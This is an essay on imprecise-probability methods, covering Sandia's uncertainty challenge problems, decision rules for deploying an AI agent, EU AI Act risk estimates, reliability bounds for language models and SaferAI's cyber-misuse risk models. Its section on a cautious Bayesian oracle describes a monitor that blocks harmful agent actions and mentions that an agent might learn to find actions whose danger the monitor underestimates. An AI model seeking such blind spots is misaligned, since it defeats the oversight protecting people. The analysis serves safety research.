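Researchers usually demonstrate a new method for handling uncertainty on examples that suit it, so rival methods are hard to compare. In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop in Albuquerque where everyone worked on the same small problems. In *Challenge problems*, Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004) hoped the problems would get risk analysts, reliability engineers and supporters of newer theories talking to one another. They recommended no method and published no solutions. A special journal issue published the participants' answers and ends with *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop* by Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues (2004).

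The first problem is a single equation,

y = (a + b)ᵃ,

with two uncertain inputs, a and b. Knowing one input tells an analyst nothing about the other. In the simplest version, the analyst has one interval for each input. In others, several equally credible experts give intervals that are nested, overlap or conflict. In the rest, b has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve, and the analyst may know the curve's mean and standard deviation only within intervals.

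The second problem concerns a mass on a damped spring, driven by a regular back-and-forth force. The task is to find how strongly the mass vibrates once its motion has settled into a steady pattern. The mass, the stiffness of the spring, the damping and the frequency of the force are all uncertain. This problem also has an exact formula, so any differences between the answers come from the treatment of uncertainty, not from numerical errors.

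### One interval for each input

Suppose a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1. Interval analysis finds the smallest and largest values of y that these ranges allow. The largest is 2, at a = b = 1. The smallest is 0.692, at b = 0 and a ≈ 0.368. Checking only the corners of the rectangle would give a minimum of 0.794, so even this small problem requires searching beyond the corners.

Interval analysis cannot narrow the probability that y exceeds 1 at all, where y exceeds 1 exactly when a + b does. The set of priors contains every distribution on the rectangle, including some that put all their probability where y is above 1 and others that put it all where y is below 1.

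If an analyst gives both inputs uniform priors and treats them as independent, the probability that b exceeds 1 − a is exactly 0.55. For any given a, this probability equals a, so the overall probability is the average value of a. The table shows how much each assumption contributes.

| Assumptions beyond the two intervals | Probability that y exceeds 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| a and b both uniform, any dependence | 0.10 to 1 |
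| a and b both uniform, independent | 0.55 |
| Logarithm of a uniform, b uniform, independent | 0.39 |

In the second row, the probability is 1 if high values of a always occur with low values of b so that the sum stays just above 1. It cannot fall below 0.10, because b exceeds 0.9 a tenth of the time and a is at least 0.1.

The problem statement supports independence, since it says that neither input is informative about the other, but it doesn't support the uniform shape. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that a uniform distribution specifies much more than an interval does, because it gives each half of the interval a probability of exactly one half. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give a similar example with three components, any of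 which could have caused a failure. An expert gives the first a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remainder equally gives each of those exactly 0.35, which is more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies.

### Conflicting experts in evidence theory

Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, here assigns probabilities to whole intervals. The *belief* in an event is the total probability of the intervals that guarantee it. Denœux describes this in *Belief functions* as the probability that the evidence implies the event. The *plausibility* of an event is the total probability of the intervals that allow it. Belief and plausibility are the event's lower and upper probabilities over all distributions that spread each interval's probability within that interval.

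In the hardest version with intervals, three experts give intervals for a and four give intervals for b. The experts on a contradict one another (see the row headings below). If the analyst weights the experts on each input equally and treats the two groups as independent, each of the twelve pairs of intervals has probability 1/12. The table shows whether y exceeds 1 for each pair.

| | b from 0 to 0.2 | b from 0.1 to 0.4 | b from 0.5 to 0.7 | b from 0.8 to 1 |
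|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a from 0.1 to 0.4** | no | no | perhaps | perhaps |
| **a from 0.5 to 0.7** | no | perhaps | perhaps | yes |
| **a from 0.8 to 1** | perhaps | perhaps | yes | yes |

In three of the twelve pairs, y must exceed 1, so the belief is 3/12 = 0.25. In nine, y can exceed 1, so the plausibility is 9/12 = 0.75. The expected value of y lies between 0.95, the average of the smallest values in each pair, and 1.25, the average of the largest.

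If the analyst keeps the equal weights but drops independence, the probability can again lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Which expert is right about a might depend on which is right about b. If high values of a always came with low values of b, for instance, none of the three "yes" pairs would occur.

Equal weighting is also an assumption, and choosing evidence theory doesn't settle how to combine conflicting experts. Sentz and Ferson survey the theory's many alternatives to equal weighting. Dempster's rule keeps only the values on which the sources agree. The three experts on *a* have no value in common, so the rule gives no answer. Ronald Yager's modified rule assigns the conflicting probability to the whole range of possible values, which here means complete ignorance about *a*.

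The calculation also takes much more computation in larger problems. *Evidence Theory*, a page in the manual of Sandia's Dakota software, explains that the program must find the minimum and maximum of the output for every combination of intervals. The problem above has only twelve combinations, but ten inputs with four intervals each would have more than a million. For slow models, Helton and colleagues propose running the model on a small sample of inputs and fitting a faster approximation to the results.

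### Probability boxes

A *probability box*, or p-box, bounds an uncertain quantity's distribution with two cumulative curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at or below each threshold. In *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016) describe a p-box as a cumulative distribution with a finite width, where the width represents missing knowledge and the shape of the curves represents random variation.

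Another version of the problem gives a single interval for a, from 0.1 to 1, and four intervals for b: 0.6 to 0.8, 0.5 to 0.7, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0 to 1. With equal weights, the upper curve for b puts a quarter of the probability at the lower end of each interval, and the lower curve puts a quarter at each upper end. For example, three lower ends and one upper end are at or below 0.5, so the probability that b is at most 0.5 lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

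Ferson and Hajagos (2004), in *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers*, calculate with p-boxes by splitting each one into intervals with probabilities attached and then forming every combination. Here, the four intervals for b, combined with the interval for a, lead to these bounds:

| Threshold | Probability that y exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 1.75 | 0 to 0.50 |

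The p-box gives no information about whether y exceeds 1, but it limits the probability of high values. Looking at a single threshold can therefore make an analysis seem less informative than it is.

The p-box loses some information because it does not record which lower end belongs with which upper end. Two of the four experts place b entirely between 0.5 and 0.8, so evidence theory gives that range a belief of 0.5, while the p-box for b guarantees it a probability of only 0.25. But a p-box is easy to draw and read, and the method can combine an interval for one input with an ordinary distribution for another. *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers* also extends the method to inputs whose dependence is completely unknown.

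Choudhary and colleagues used p-boxes on a later Sandia challenge, from 2014, about a fleet of 450 storage tanks. Only six tanks had provided data, and the strength of the metal had been measured at ten places on one tank. They found that the probability of failure could be as high as 0.0034 and judged the tanks unsafe. They acknowledge that their approach gives wider ranges than a conventional analysis, sometimes much wider, because it adds no convenient assumptions where data are missing.

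### Intersection, union or average

In *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, de Cooman and Troffaes (2004) solved every version of the first problem with Walley's theory. A *lower prevision* in this theory is a buying price for an uncertain reward, equal to the lowest expected value over a set of distributions. If the experts' intervals share at least one value, they trust all the experts and take the intersection. If the intervals conflict, they suggest trying to identify and drop the unreliable experts. If that fails, they take the union, which assumes only that at least one expert is right.

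| Information about a and b | Range for the expected value of y |
|---|---|
| One interval each | 0.69 to 2.00 |
| Seven experts, nested intervals | 1.05 to 1.20 |
| Seven experts, overlapping intervals | 1.05 to 1.12 |
| Seven experts, conflicting intervals | 0.69 to 2.00 |
| Interval for a; b lognormal, parameters within intervals | 1.01 to 4.08 |
| Interval for a; b lognormal, parameters known exactly | 1.06 to 2.87 |

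With seven conflicting experts, the analyst gets the same result as with a single pair of intervals. This is reasonable if any one of the experts might be the only reliable source. But the result can change abruptly when the rule switches from intersection to union. In a version with four overlapping intervals for b, the intersection runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and the expected value of y from 0.96 to 1.70. If one expert lowered an upper limit from 0.7 to 0.59, the intersection would be empty, and taking the union would widen the range for the expected value to 0.69 to 2.00. Averaging avoids this jump, but it never gives the experts' estimates more weight when they agree.

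In the last two rows, the expected value can exceed 2 because a lognormal b has no upper limit. These rows are also more informative about the probability that y exceeds 1, which is at least 0.58 when the lognormal parameters are known only to lie within intervals and at least 0.89 when they are known exactly.

The last row gives a single-prior calculation for the conflicting case with seven experts, for comparison with the earlier answers. It keeps the equal weights and independence, and adds a uniform distribution within each expert's interval.

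| Treatment of the seven conflicting experts | Probability that y exceeds 1 |
|---|---|
| Union of the intervals | 0 to 1 |
| Equal weights, unknown dependence | 0 to 1 |
| Equal weights, independent | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Equal weights, independent, uniform within each interval | 0.54 |

The aggregation rule and the assumption about dependence matter more here than which theory the analyst uses. An analyst using evidence theory can get the first row's answer by choosing the union, and one using Walley's theory can get the third row's by choosing equal weights. The 0.54 in the last row is almost the same as the 0.55 from uniform priors in the simplest problem. A reader who saw only those two numbers could not tell that seven experts had disagreed in one case and that there was no disagreement in the other.

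### Objections from people who interview experts

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) reject the alternatives to probability, arguing that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They also argue that the challenge problems are unlike anything an analyst could realistically obtain from experts, but they solve some of the problems with a Bayesian method that allows for imprecision in what experts say. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in Prior Elicitations*, develop the idea further. Many distributions fit an expert's few statements, so they treat the expert's distribution as unknown and give it a prior. This lets Bayesians avoid treating experts as exact, but it still requires a prior over possible distributions, and a bare interval gives little guidance in choosing one.

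Roger Cooke, who led the expert-judgment work at Delft University of Technology, makes the practical objection more bluntly in *The anatomy of the squizzel* (2004). He reports that none of Delft's more than 10,000 elicitations had produced situations as "bizarre" as those in the challenge. Experts there had no trouble stating the percentiles of a distribution. Analysts scored them on questions with known answers and gave the better performers more weight, which usually worked better than equal weights. The Sandia problems include no such record of performance, so the analyst can choose only among rules that treat good and bad experts alike.

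Cooke also complains that many alternative theories come with no explanation of what their numbers mean in terms of choices. De Cooman and Troffaes share this concern and prefer lower previsions to belief functions partly because a lower prevision can be interpreted as a buying price, which has a clear meaning.

Cooke illustrates the effect of dependence with a study of nitrogen oxide emissions from about two million Dutch petrol cars. If the uncertainty about each car were independent, the errors would mostly cancel, and a 90% interval for total yearly emissions would run from 74.9 to 75.1 million kilograms. If the errors were perfectly correlated, it would run from 11.4 to 137.1 million. The actual dependence was between these extremes, but even weak dependence between cars mattered, because the rank correlation was only 0.04 between two randomly chosen cars but 0.99 between two groups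 of 10,000 cars.

The order of the steps can also matter. In the same study, averaging three experts' distributions before running the emissions model gave a noticeably different result from running the model for each expert and averaging afterwards. De Cooman and Troffaes prove that their intersections and unions are the same whether the analyst combines the experts on each input before or after joining the two inputs.

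### Later challenges with data

The 2002 problems test how methods combine information about inputs and carry it through a formula. They barely test learning, because they include no observations of y. Generalized Bayes' rule is therefore not used, and belief inertia, prior-data conflict and dilation cannot arise. A measurement of y would have raised harder questions. For example, if y were found to be exactly 1, a + b would have to equal 1, but a could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

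A later collection, *Challenge problems for uncertainty assessments from sparse information*, does include small samples. In its first problem, the data are six zeros from a process that produces only zeros and ones, and the task is to draw inferences from them. With s = 2, the imprecise beta model puts the probability that the next result is a one between 0 and 0.25.

*The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Agrell, Crespo and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. NASA and DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gave teams a computer model with roughly ten inputs. Some inputs varied at random, some had fixed but unknown values, and the teams controlled the rest. Teams could request data, up to a fixed limit, from a simulated "real" system. They chose the control settings and received a batch of outputs that depended on the true values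 of the unknown inputs.

Each team had to supply a probability distribution for the random inputs and a set containing the true values of the unknown constants. It also had to say how the amount of data affected its answer. Since the organisers know the true constants, they can check whether a team's set contains them, whereas the 2002 problems had no true value of y to check against.

Random outputs seldom rule out a candidate value completely, so generalized Bayes' rule alone would hardly shrink the set of candidates. To shrink it further, a team must decide how poorly a value has to fit the data before excluding it. A stricter cut-off makes the set smaller but increases the risk of excluding the true value.

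The teams then had to choose control settings based on the worst case over their set. In one task, they had to find the settings with the best worst-case performance, and in another, those with the lowest worst-case probability of failure. In a third, they had to find the best worst-case performance among settings that kept the probability of failure below one in 1,000, and then below one in 10,000, for every value in the set.

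## Making decisions with a set of posteriors

The NASA and DNV teams had to use the worst case, but a developer usually has to choose the decision rule as well as the action. After four failures in 20 trials, the AI agent's chance of failing on its next task ranges from 0.042 to 0.150 across the set of posteriors, because the experts' priors differ in mean and strength. Suppose a company policy forbids deployment if this chance is above 0.05. The policy would allow deployment under some of the posteriors and forbid it under others, and the set doesn't include a ranking of them.

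### Deploy, restrict or delay

A 5% limit suits a developer who loses 19 times as much from a failure as they earn from a success, because expected gains and losses then balance at a 5% chance of failure. In the table below, deploying the agent earns 20 units if a task succeeds and loses 380 if it fails. The developer can also restrict the agent to tasks with half the stakes and pay 1 unit for supervision, or deploy it with an insurance policy that costs 4 units and pays out 20 after a failure. Delaying earns and costs nothing.

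| Action | Task succeeds | Task fails | Expected value at 0.042 | Expected value at 0.150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 20 | −380 | 3.3 | −40 |
| Deploy with insurance | 16 | −364 | 0.2 | −41 |
| Restrict | 9 | −191 | 0.7 | −21 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Maximin expected utility* selects the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Here it selects delay, because every other action has an expected loss of at least 21 units under at least one posterior.

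*Interval dominance* removes an action only if its maximum expected value is below another action's minimum. Delay has the highest minimum, 0, and no action's maximum is below 0, so all four actions remain.

*Maximality* compares actions in pairs and removes one if a single alternative does better under every posterior. This removes the insurance policy, which is worth buying only if the chance of failure is above 20%. Restriction remains because it does better than delay when that chance is 4.2% and better than full deployment when it is 15.0%.

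*E-admissibility*, the core of Levi's rule, keeps an action only if it is the best available action under at least one posterior. Deployment is best below 5% and delay is best above it. Restriction is never best, so only deployment and delay remain.

Hurwicz's criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, also gives one answer. The developer would deploy only if the best case had more than 92% of the weight, and would otherwise delay. Since every action except delay gets worse as the chance of failure rises, choosing a weight amounts to choosing a single chance of failure between 0.042 and 0.150 and acting on it.

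Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves that every E-admissible action is also maximal, and that every maximal action survives interval dominance. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance may each leave several actions, and they leave fewer as the set of distributions shrinks. Maximin usually selects one action even under complete ignorance. Its choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. In one of Troffaes's examples, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 either way, but some other available bet has a higher expected value at every probability in that range.

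Troffaes also gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. A maximal action can be worse than choosing at random between two others. In the deployment table, tossing a fair coin to decide between deployment and delay beats restriction by exactly 1 unit under every posterior. A developer who still prefers restriction probably cares about avoiding a loss of 380 in a way the table leaves out.

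One way to include that concern is to judge each option by its worst outcomes instead of its average. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines maximin with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If that share is 100%, the rule becomes ordinary maximin expected utility, and if the set also contains only one distribution, it becomes ordinary expected utility. In the worst 10% of outcomes, deployment loses an average of 147 units if the chance of failure is 0.042 and 380 if it is 0.150. Restriction and insurance also lose heavily at both ends of this range. A developer this averse to large losses would therefore delay under every posterior, so the disagreement between the posteriors would no longer affect the decision.

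### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raises a well-known objection to rules that leave several actions permissible. He imagines someone whose probability for rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and who knows that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5.

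In Elga's example, a person is offered two bets, one right after the other. Applied to rain, bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Accepting both guarantees $5. Someone with a single probability for rain always has reason to accept at least one, since A is attractive when that probability is below 0.6 and B when it is above 0.4. If the person's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, E-admissibility permits either accepting or refusing each bet when it is considered alone. The person may therefore refuse both and give up a sure $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational and concludes that rational people must have precise probabilities.

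Elga examines several ways to stop people from refusing both bets. People could bet according to the midpoint of their range of probabilities, but they would then act on one exact number, which imprecise belief was meant to avoid. Their range could narrow to fit each choice they make, but then putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain. Or they could be required to accept B if they had refused A. Elga replies that B offers someone who cares only about money the same gains and losses whether or not A came first, so the earlier refusal should make no difference.

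Levi had already accepted that such a double refusal can be rational. Other defenders think Elga overlooked a rule that works, maximin. Under this rule, a person who has accepted A will also accept B, because a certain $5 is better than a possible expected loss of $5. A person who has refused A will also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50. Someone who foresees this knows that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, and so accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against maximin, but points out that the rule can require people to pay to avoid information, as in the warning flag example.

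In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that people who use maximin never refuse both of Elga's bets if they remember their earlier choice and are certain that they will stay rational and keep the same beliefs. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit refusing both. Elga's argument is therefore a stronger objection to those three rules than to sets of probabilities themselves.

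Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, repairs the permissive approach by having people consider what their future selves might do. Someone who refuses A may later refuse B too, but someone who accepts A makes an acceptable pair of choices whatever they do about B, so they should accept A. Sud admits that this fails in more complicated problems, for example when each stage offers three or more options and no first choice guarantees an acceptable sequence.

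Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that the maximin defence assumes people can predict their own choices. Someone with no settled view about rain in London on a distant date might accept a bet at ten o'clock and refuse it five minutes later. If that instability is typical of imprecise belief, nobody can rely on what they will do about B. This is a good objection to maximin as a description of people, but it is weaker against an organisation that has adopted maximin as a written policy. The organisation still needs to consider related choices together, because two teams that each reject a project on its own worst case could turn down a pair that would be certain to make money.

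### Plans made before the trials

In the warning flag example, the plan that looked best in advance stopped looking best once a flag appeared. The same can happen with the AI agent's trials. Suppose the developer must decide before the 20 trials how many failures to tolerate, and that deployment earns 4 units more than in the table whatever happens, so it breaks even at a failure rate of 6%. The expected values below are for two of the experts' priors, both with a mean of 0.05, but one with strength 100 and the other with strength 10.

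| Plan | Strength 100 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy after at most one failure | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Deploy after at most two failures | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Deploy whatever happens | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The strong prior gives each of these plans its lowest value of any prior in the set, so the plan with the best worst case is to tolerate two failures. But if two failures occur, the posterior range is 0.025 to 0.083. At 0.083, deployment has an expected loss of 9.3 units, so a developer who applies maximin after seeing them will delay.

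The plan and the later choice are made to guard against different priors. Before the trials, the plan has to be evaluated under a single prior across every possible result. The least favourable is the strong prior, under which good results are of little value because they hardly change the estimate. After two failures, the least favourable is the weak prior, under which the failures are strong evidence of danger. Before the trials, the plan looked very good under the weak prior, which gave a 56% chance of no failures.

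The developer can follow the plan or choose again. Elga's reasoning favours choosing again, since the earlier plan does not change the consequences of deploying now. But a published plan stops a developer from moving the limit after seeing the results, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it. In this example the better plan guarantees only about 0.1 units more than the stricter one, so setting the limit at one failure would give up little and avoid the conflict.

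### Choosing which number to compare with the limit

Most safety rules set a limit but don't specify which estimate it applies to. The next table applies the 5% limit to the agent's 20 trials in four ways. The central prior has a mean of 0.03 and a strength of 55, the middle of the experts' ranges. The last three columns show how often agents with different true failure rates would pass each test.

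| Number compared with 5% | Most failures allowed | Approved at 2% | Approved at 10% | Approved at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end, near-ignorance with s = 1 | 0 | 67% | 12% | 1% |
| Upper end, experts' priors | 1 | 94% | 39% | 7% |
| Posterior mean, central prior | 2 | 99% | 68% | 21% |
| Lower end, experts' priors | 5 | nearly 100% | 99% | 80% |

Testing the lower end hardly ever blocks a safe agent, but it approves almost every agent whose failure rate is twice the limit. Testing the upper end is stricter, but with the experts' priors it still approves 39% of those agents. The upper end offers much less protection than an upper confidence limit would, because it is the highest *average* failure rate under any posterior and the experts had already ruled out prior means above 5%.

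The tests also create different incentives to gather evidence. Under near-ignorance, the upper end starts at 1, so the developer needs at least 19 trials without a failure to win approval. With the experts' priors, the upper end starts at exactly 5%, so the agent passes untested, and running trials can only put that approval at risk. If the limit were 4%, the developer would need 25 trials without a failure under the experts' priors. Testing the lower end gives the developer no reason to run trials under either set, because an untested agent already passes.

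European law leaves a similar choice open. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. An assessor could use an upper estimate of the probability as a precaution or a lower one to avoid unnecessary regulation. Companies make some of these assessments themselves, so Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. For example, a company that estimates probability by observed frequency has a reason to collect little data, since an unrecorded harm gets a probability of zero.

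The definition of the event can matter as much as the choice of bound. An agent that fails on 5% of its tasks has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 tasks. Multiplying severity by probability can also make a catastrophic but unlikely harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which a regulator considers how bad a harm would be before how likely it is. They also recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability. That would expose an interpretation chosen for convenience, but someone must still decide which estimate counts. It seems best for the regulator to fix the set of priors, the event and the bound before the developer runs any trials.

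### A cautious Bayesian oracle

Thresholds can also apply to single actions while an AI system is running. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate program that estimates the chance that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The program starts with one prior over many hypotheses about how the world works and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than an average across hypotheses.

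The program ranks hypotheses by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 2%, 5% or 20%, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 20 trials without a failure, the posterior probabilities are 0.787, 0.211 and 0.002.

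| Estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior average | 0.027 |
| Highest plausible, α = 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Highest plausible, α = 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest plausible, α = 0.001 | 0.20 |

A large α can make the "cautious" estimate lower than the ordinary average. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior probability, the program will keep that hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is kept, the highest plausible estimate is never below the true chance of harm. If the true rate is 20%, an α of 0.001 guarantees this with probability of about 99%, while an α of 0.1 gives no guarantee. The proof also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start.

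Unlike generalized Bayes' rule, this method drops implausible hypotheses, so a far-fetched one can't block every action. However, the developer has to choose α as well as the harm threshold.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and "died" if a reward was too high. With α near 0, the program blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the program performed much like one that used the ordinary posterior average, with sometimes fewer deaths and sometimes more. The guarantee is useful in theory, but these results give little reason to expect a better balance between safety and reward in practice.

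Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem. Another is that a real system would have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

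## Interval estimates for AI systems and AI risk models

Few analysts have used sets of priors to assess AI systems. The closest application is *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the chance that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. Published models of AI misuse usually combine experts' opinions into a single probability distribution rather than using a set of priors.

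### Reliability bounds for language models

HIP-LLM divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python exercises. Each subdomain has its own unknown success rate. The rates within a domain come from a shared beta distribution, so good results in one subdomain raise the estimates for the others in that domain. Results in one domain do not affect the estimates for another. The overall success rate is an average weighted by how often users ask for each kind of task. Reliability engineers call these weights the *operational profile*.

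The mean and strength of the shared beta distribution are also unknown. The mean has a beta prior with parameters a and b, and the strength has a gamma prior with parameters c and d. An assessor gives an interval for each of the four parameters, and each combination of values from these intervals defines one prior in the set.

Such intervals can easily include more than the assessor intended. In one example, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into values of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives a mean of 8/12 = 0.67, well below the assessor's lower bound of 0.8. Stating an interval for the mean itself would avoid the problem.

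The paper's introductory example has the opposite fault. A coin lands heads 3 times in 10, and the set contains every beta prior with α and β between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β), which ranges from 4/14 ≈ 0.29 (at α = 1, β = 3) to 6/14 ≈ 0.43 (at α = 3, β = 1). The paper gives a range just over half as wide, 0.31 to 0.38, whose endpoints match the priors with α = 1, β = 2 and α = 2, β = 1.

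HIP-LLM has no simple formula for its bounds, so it tries 160 combinations of the four numbers in each domain and keeps the most extreme results. This search can miss the true extremes, so the reported ranges may be somewhat too narrow.

### Benchmark results and single-prior baselines

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The operational profile made a large difference for GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Its weighted success rate falls from 0.87 to 0.59 when the harder benchmark's share of use rises from 10% to 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers the rate only from 0.89 to 0.85.

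The paper has no data on real use, so it weights each benchmark by its number of questions. With those weights, GPT-4o's accuracy figures imply an overall success rate of about 0.68. But the paper's graph of expected reliability shows all four models between 0.80 and 0.87, so either the graph or the accuracy table must be wrong.

They also compared HIP-LLM with single-prior methods on simulated data, where the true overall success rate was 0.586. The table shows the results for 1,900 simulated tasks and a known operational profile. HiBayES is an earlier hierarchical method with a single prior.

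| Method | Posterior median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| Separate informative priors | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

The informative priors had an unfair advantage because they were centred on the true success rates. HIP-LLM's range of medians is only 0.008 wide and excludes the true value, although its 90% interval contains that value. With 1,900 tasks, the choice of prior hardly matters, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited sample. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the range of medians as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions. That is not cautious enough, because the posterior with a median of 0.574 gives a 50% probability that the true rate is lower.

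Some of the published results from a second simulation, with ten times as many tasks, are impossible. HIP-LLM's 90% interval contains all of its posterior medians by definition, but with the true operational profile, the reported medians run from 0.578 to 0.580 and the reported interval runs from 0.583 to 0.602. The simulations are therefore more useful as illustrations of the method than as tests of it.

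HIP-LLM's most useful addition is its forecast for a run of tasks. If the success rate for one task lies between 0.84 and 0.86, the chance of six successes in a row lies between 0.35 and 0.40. For 20 in a row, it lies between 0.03 and 0.05. The range for 20 is narrower, but its upper end is 1.6 times its lower end, compared with 1.15 times for six.

These forecasts assume that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude AI agents that carry information from one task to the next. They examined the effect of memory only by raising the assumed success rate on one benchmark from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. Changing the success rate doesn't account for dependence between tasks, which would make 300 answers less informative than 300 independent ones.

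### How SaferAI models AI-assisted cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI published two papers on quantitative risk models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by highly capable states.

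For each kind of attack, the risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. These factors are estimated first for attackers who get no useful help from AI, and then for attackers with an AI system that can solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty.

For each factor, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. The modellers fit a beta distribution to these answers, or a stretched version of one for quantities such as money. In each round, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. After many rounds, the results form one distribution of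 annual damage.

This distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the experts' opinions. Unlike a set of priors, it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own doubts. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that imprecise probability represents interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but chose a Bayesian network instead, partly because calculations with sets can be demanding.

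Nine human experts assessed the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the only one of the nine risk models with a human panel. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts. When both groups assessed the ransomware model, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Estimates of the increase in total damage due to AI could differ by a factor of more than ten. The published spread for the other eight models does not include this difference between human and simulated experts.

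The shape of a distribution can also reverse a conclusion. In two of the nine models, expected damage fell when attackers gained the best AI available in October 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought current AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to those experts' narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For quantities, the modellers calculate the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. In an invented example of the second effect, the number of attackers without AI has a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If the values with AI are 8, 12 and 16, the best guess rises but the mean falls to 12.

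The team warns against basing decisions on its exact figures. The models are more useful for showing which judgments matter, and publishing the numbers lets other experts dispute specific ones.

### Updating one step of an attack

SaferAI's network takes in benchmark scores, but it does not use Bayes' rule to learn from recorded attacks. One of its elicited probabilities can show what such learning would look like with a set of priors. After breaking into a small company's systems, ransomware attackers have to get their own code to run. The modellers put their chance of succeeding at 50%, with a 5th percentile of 20% and a 95th percentile of 90%.

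A reviewer also assessed this number. To check their review process, the team replaced three of twelve estimates with false ones and warned the reviewer that some might be false. They changed the best guess for this step to 85%. The reviewer thought that was a little high and suggested 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. The false number may well have pulled the reviewer's answer upwards, so their actual disagreement with the team could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

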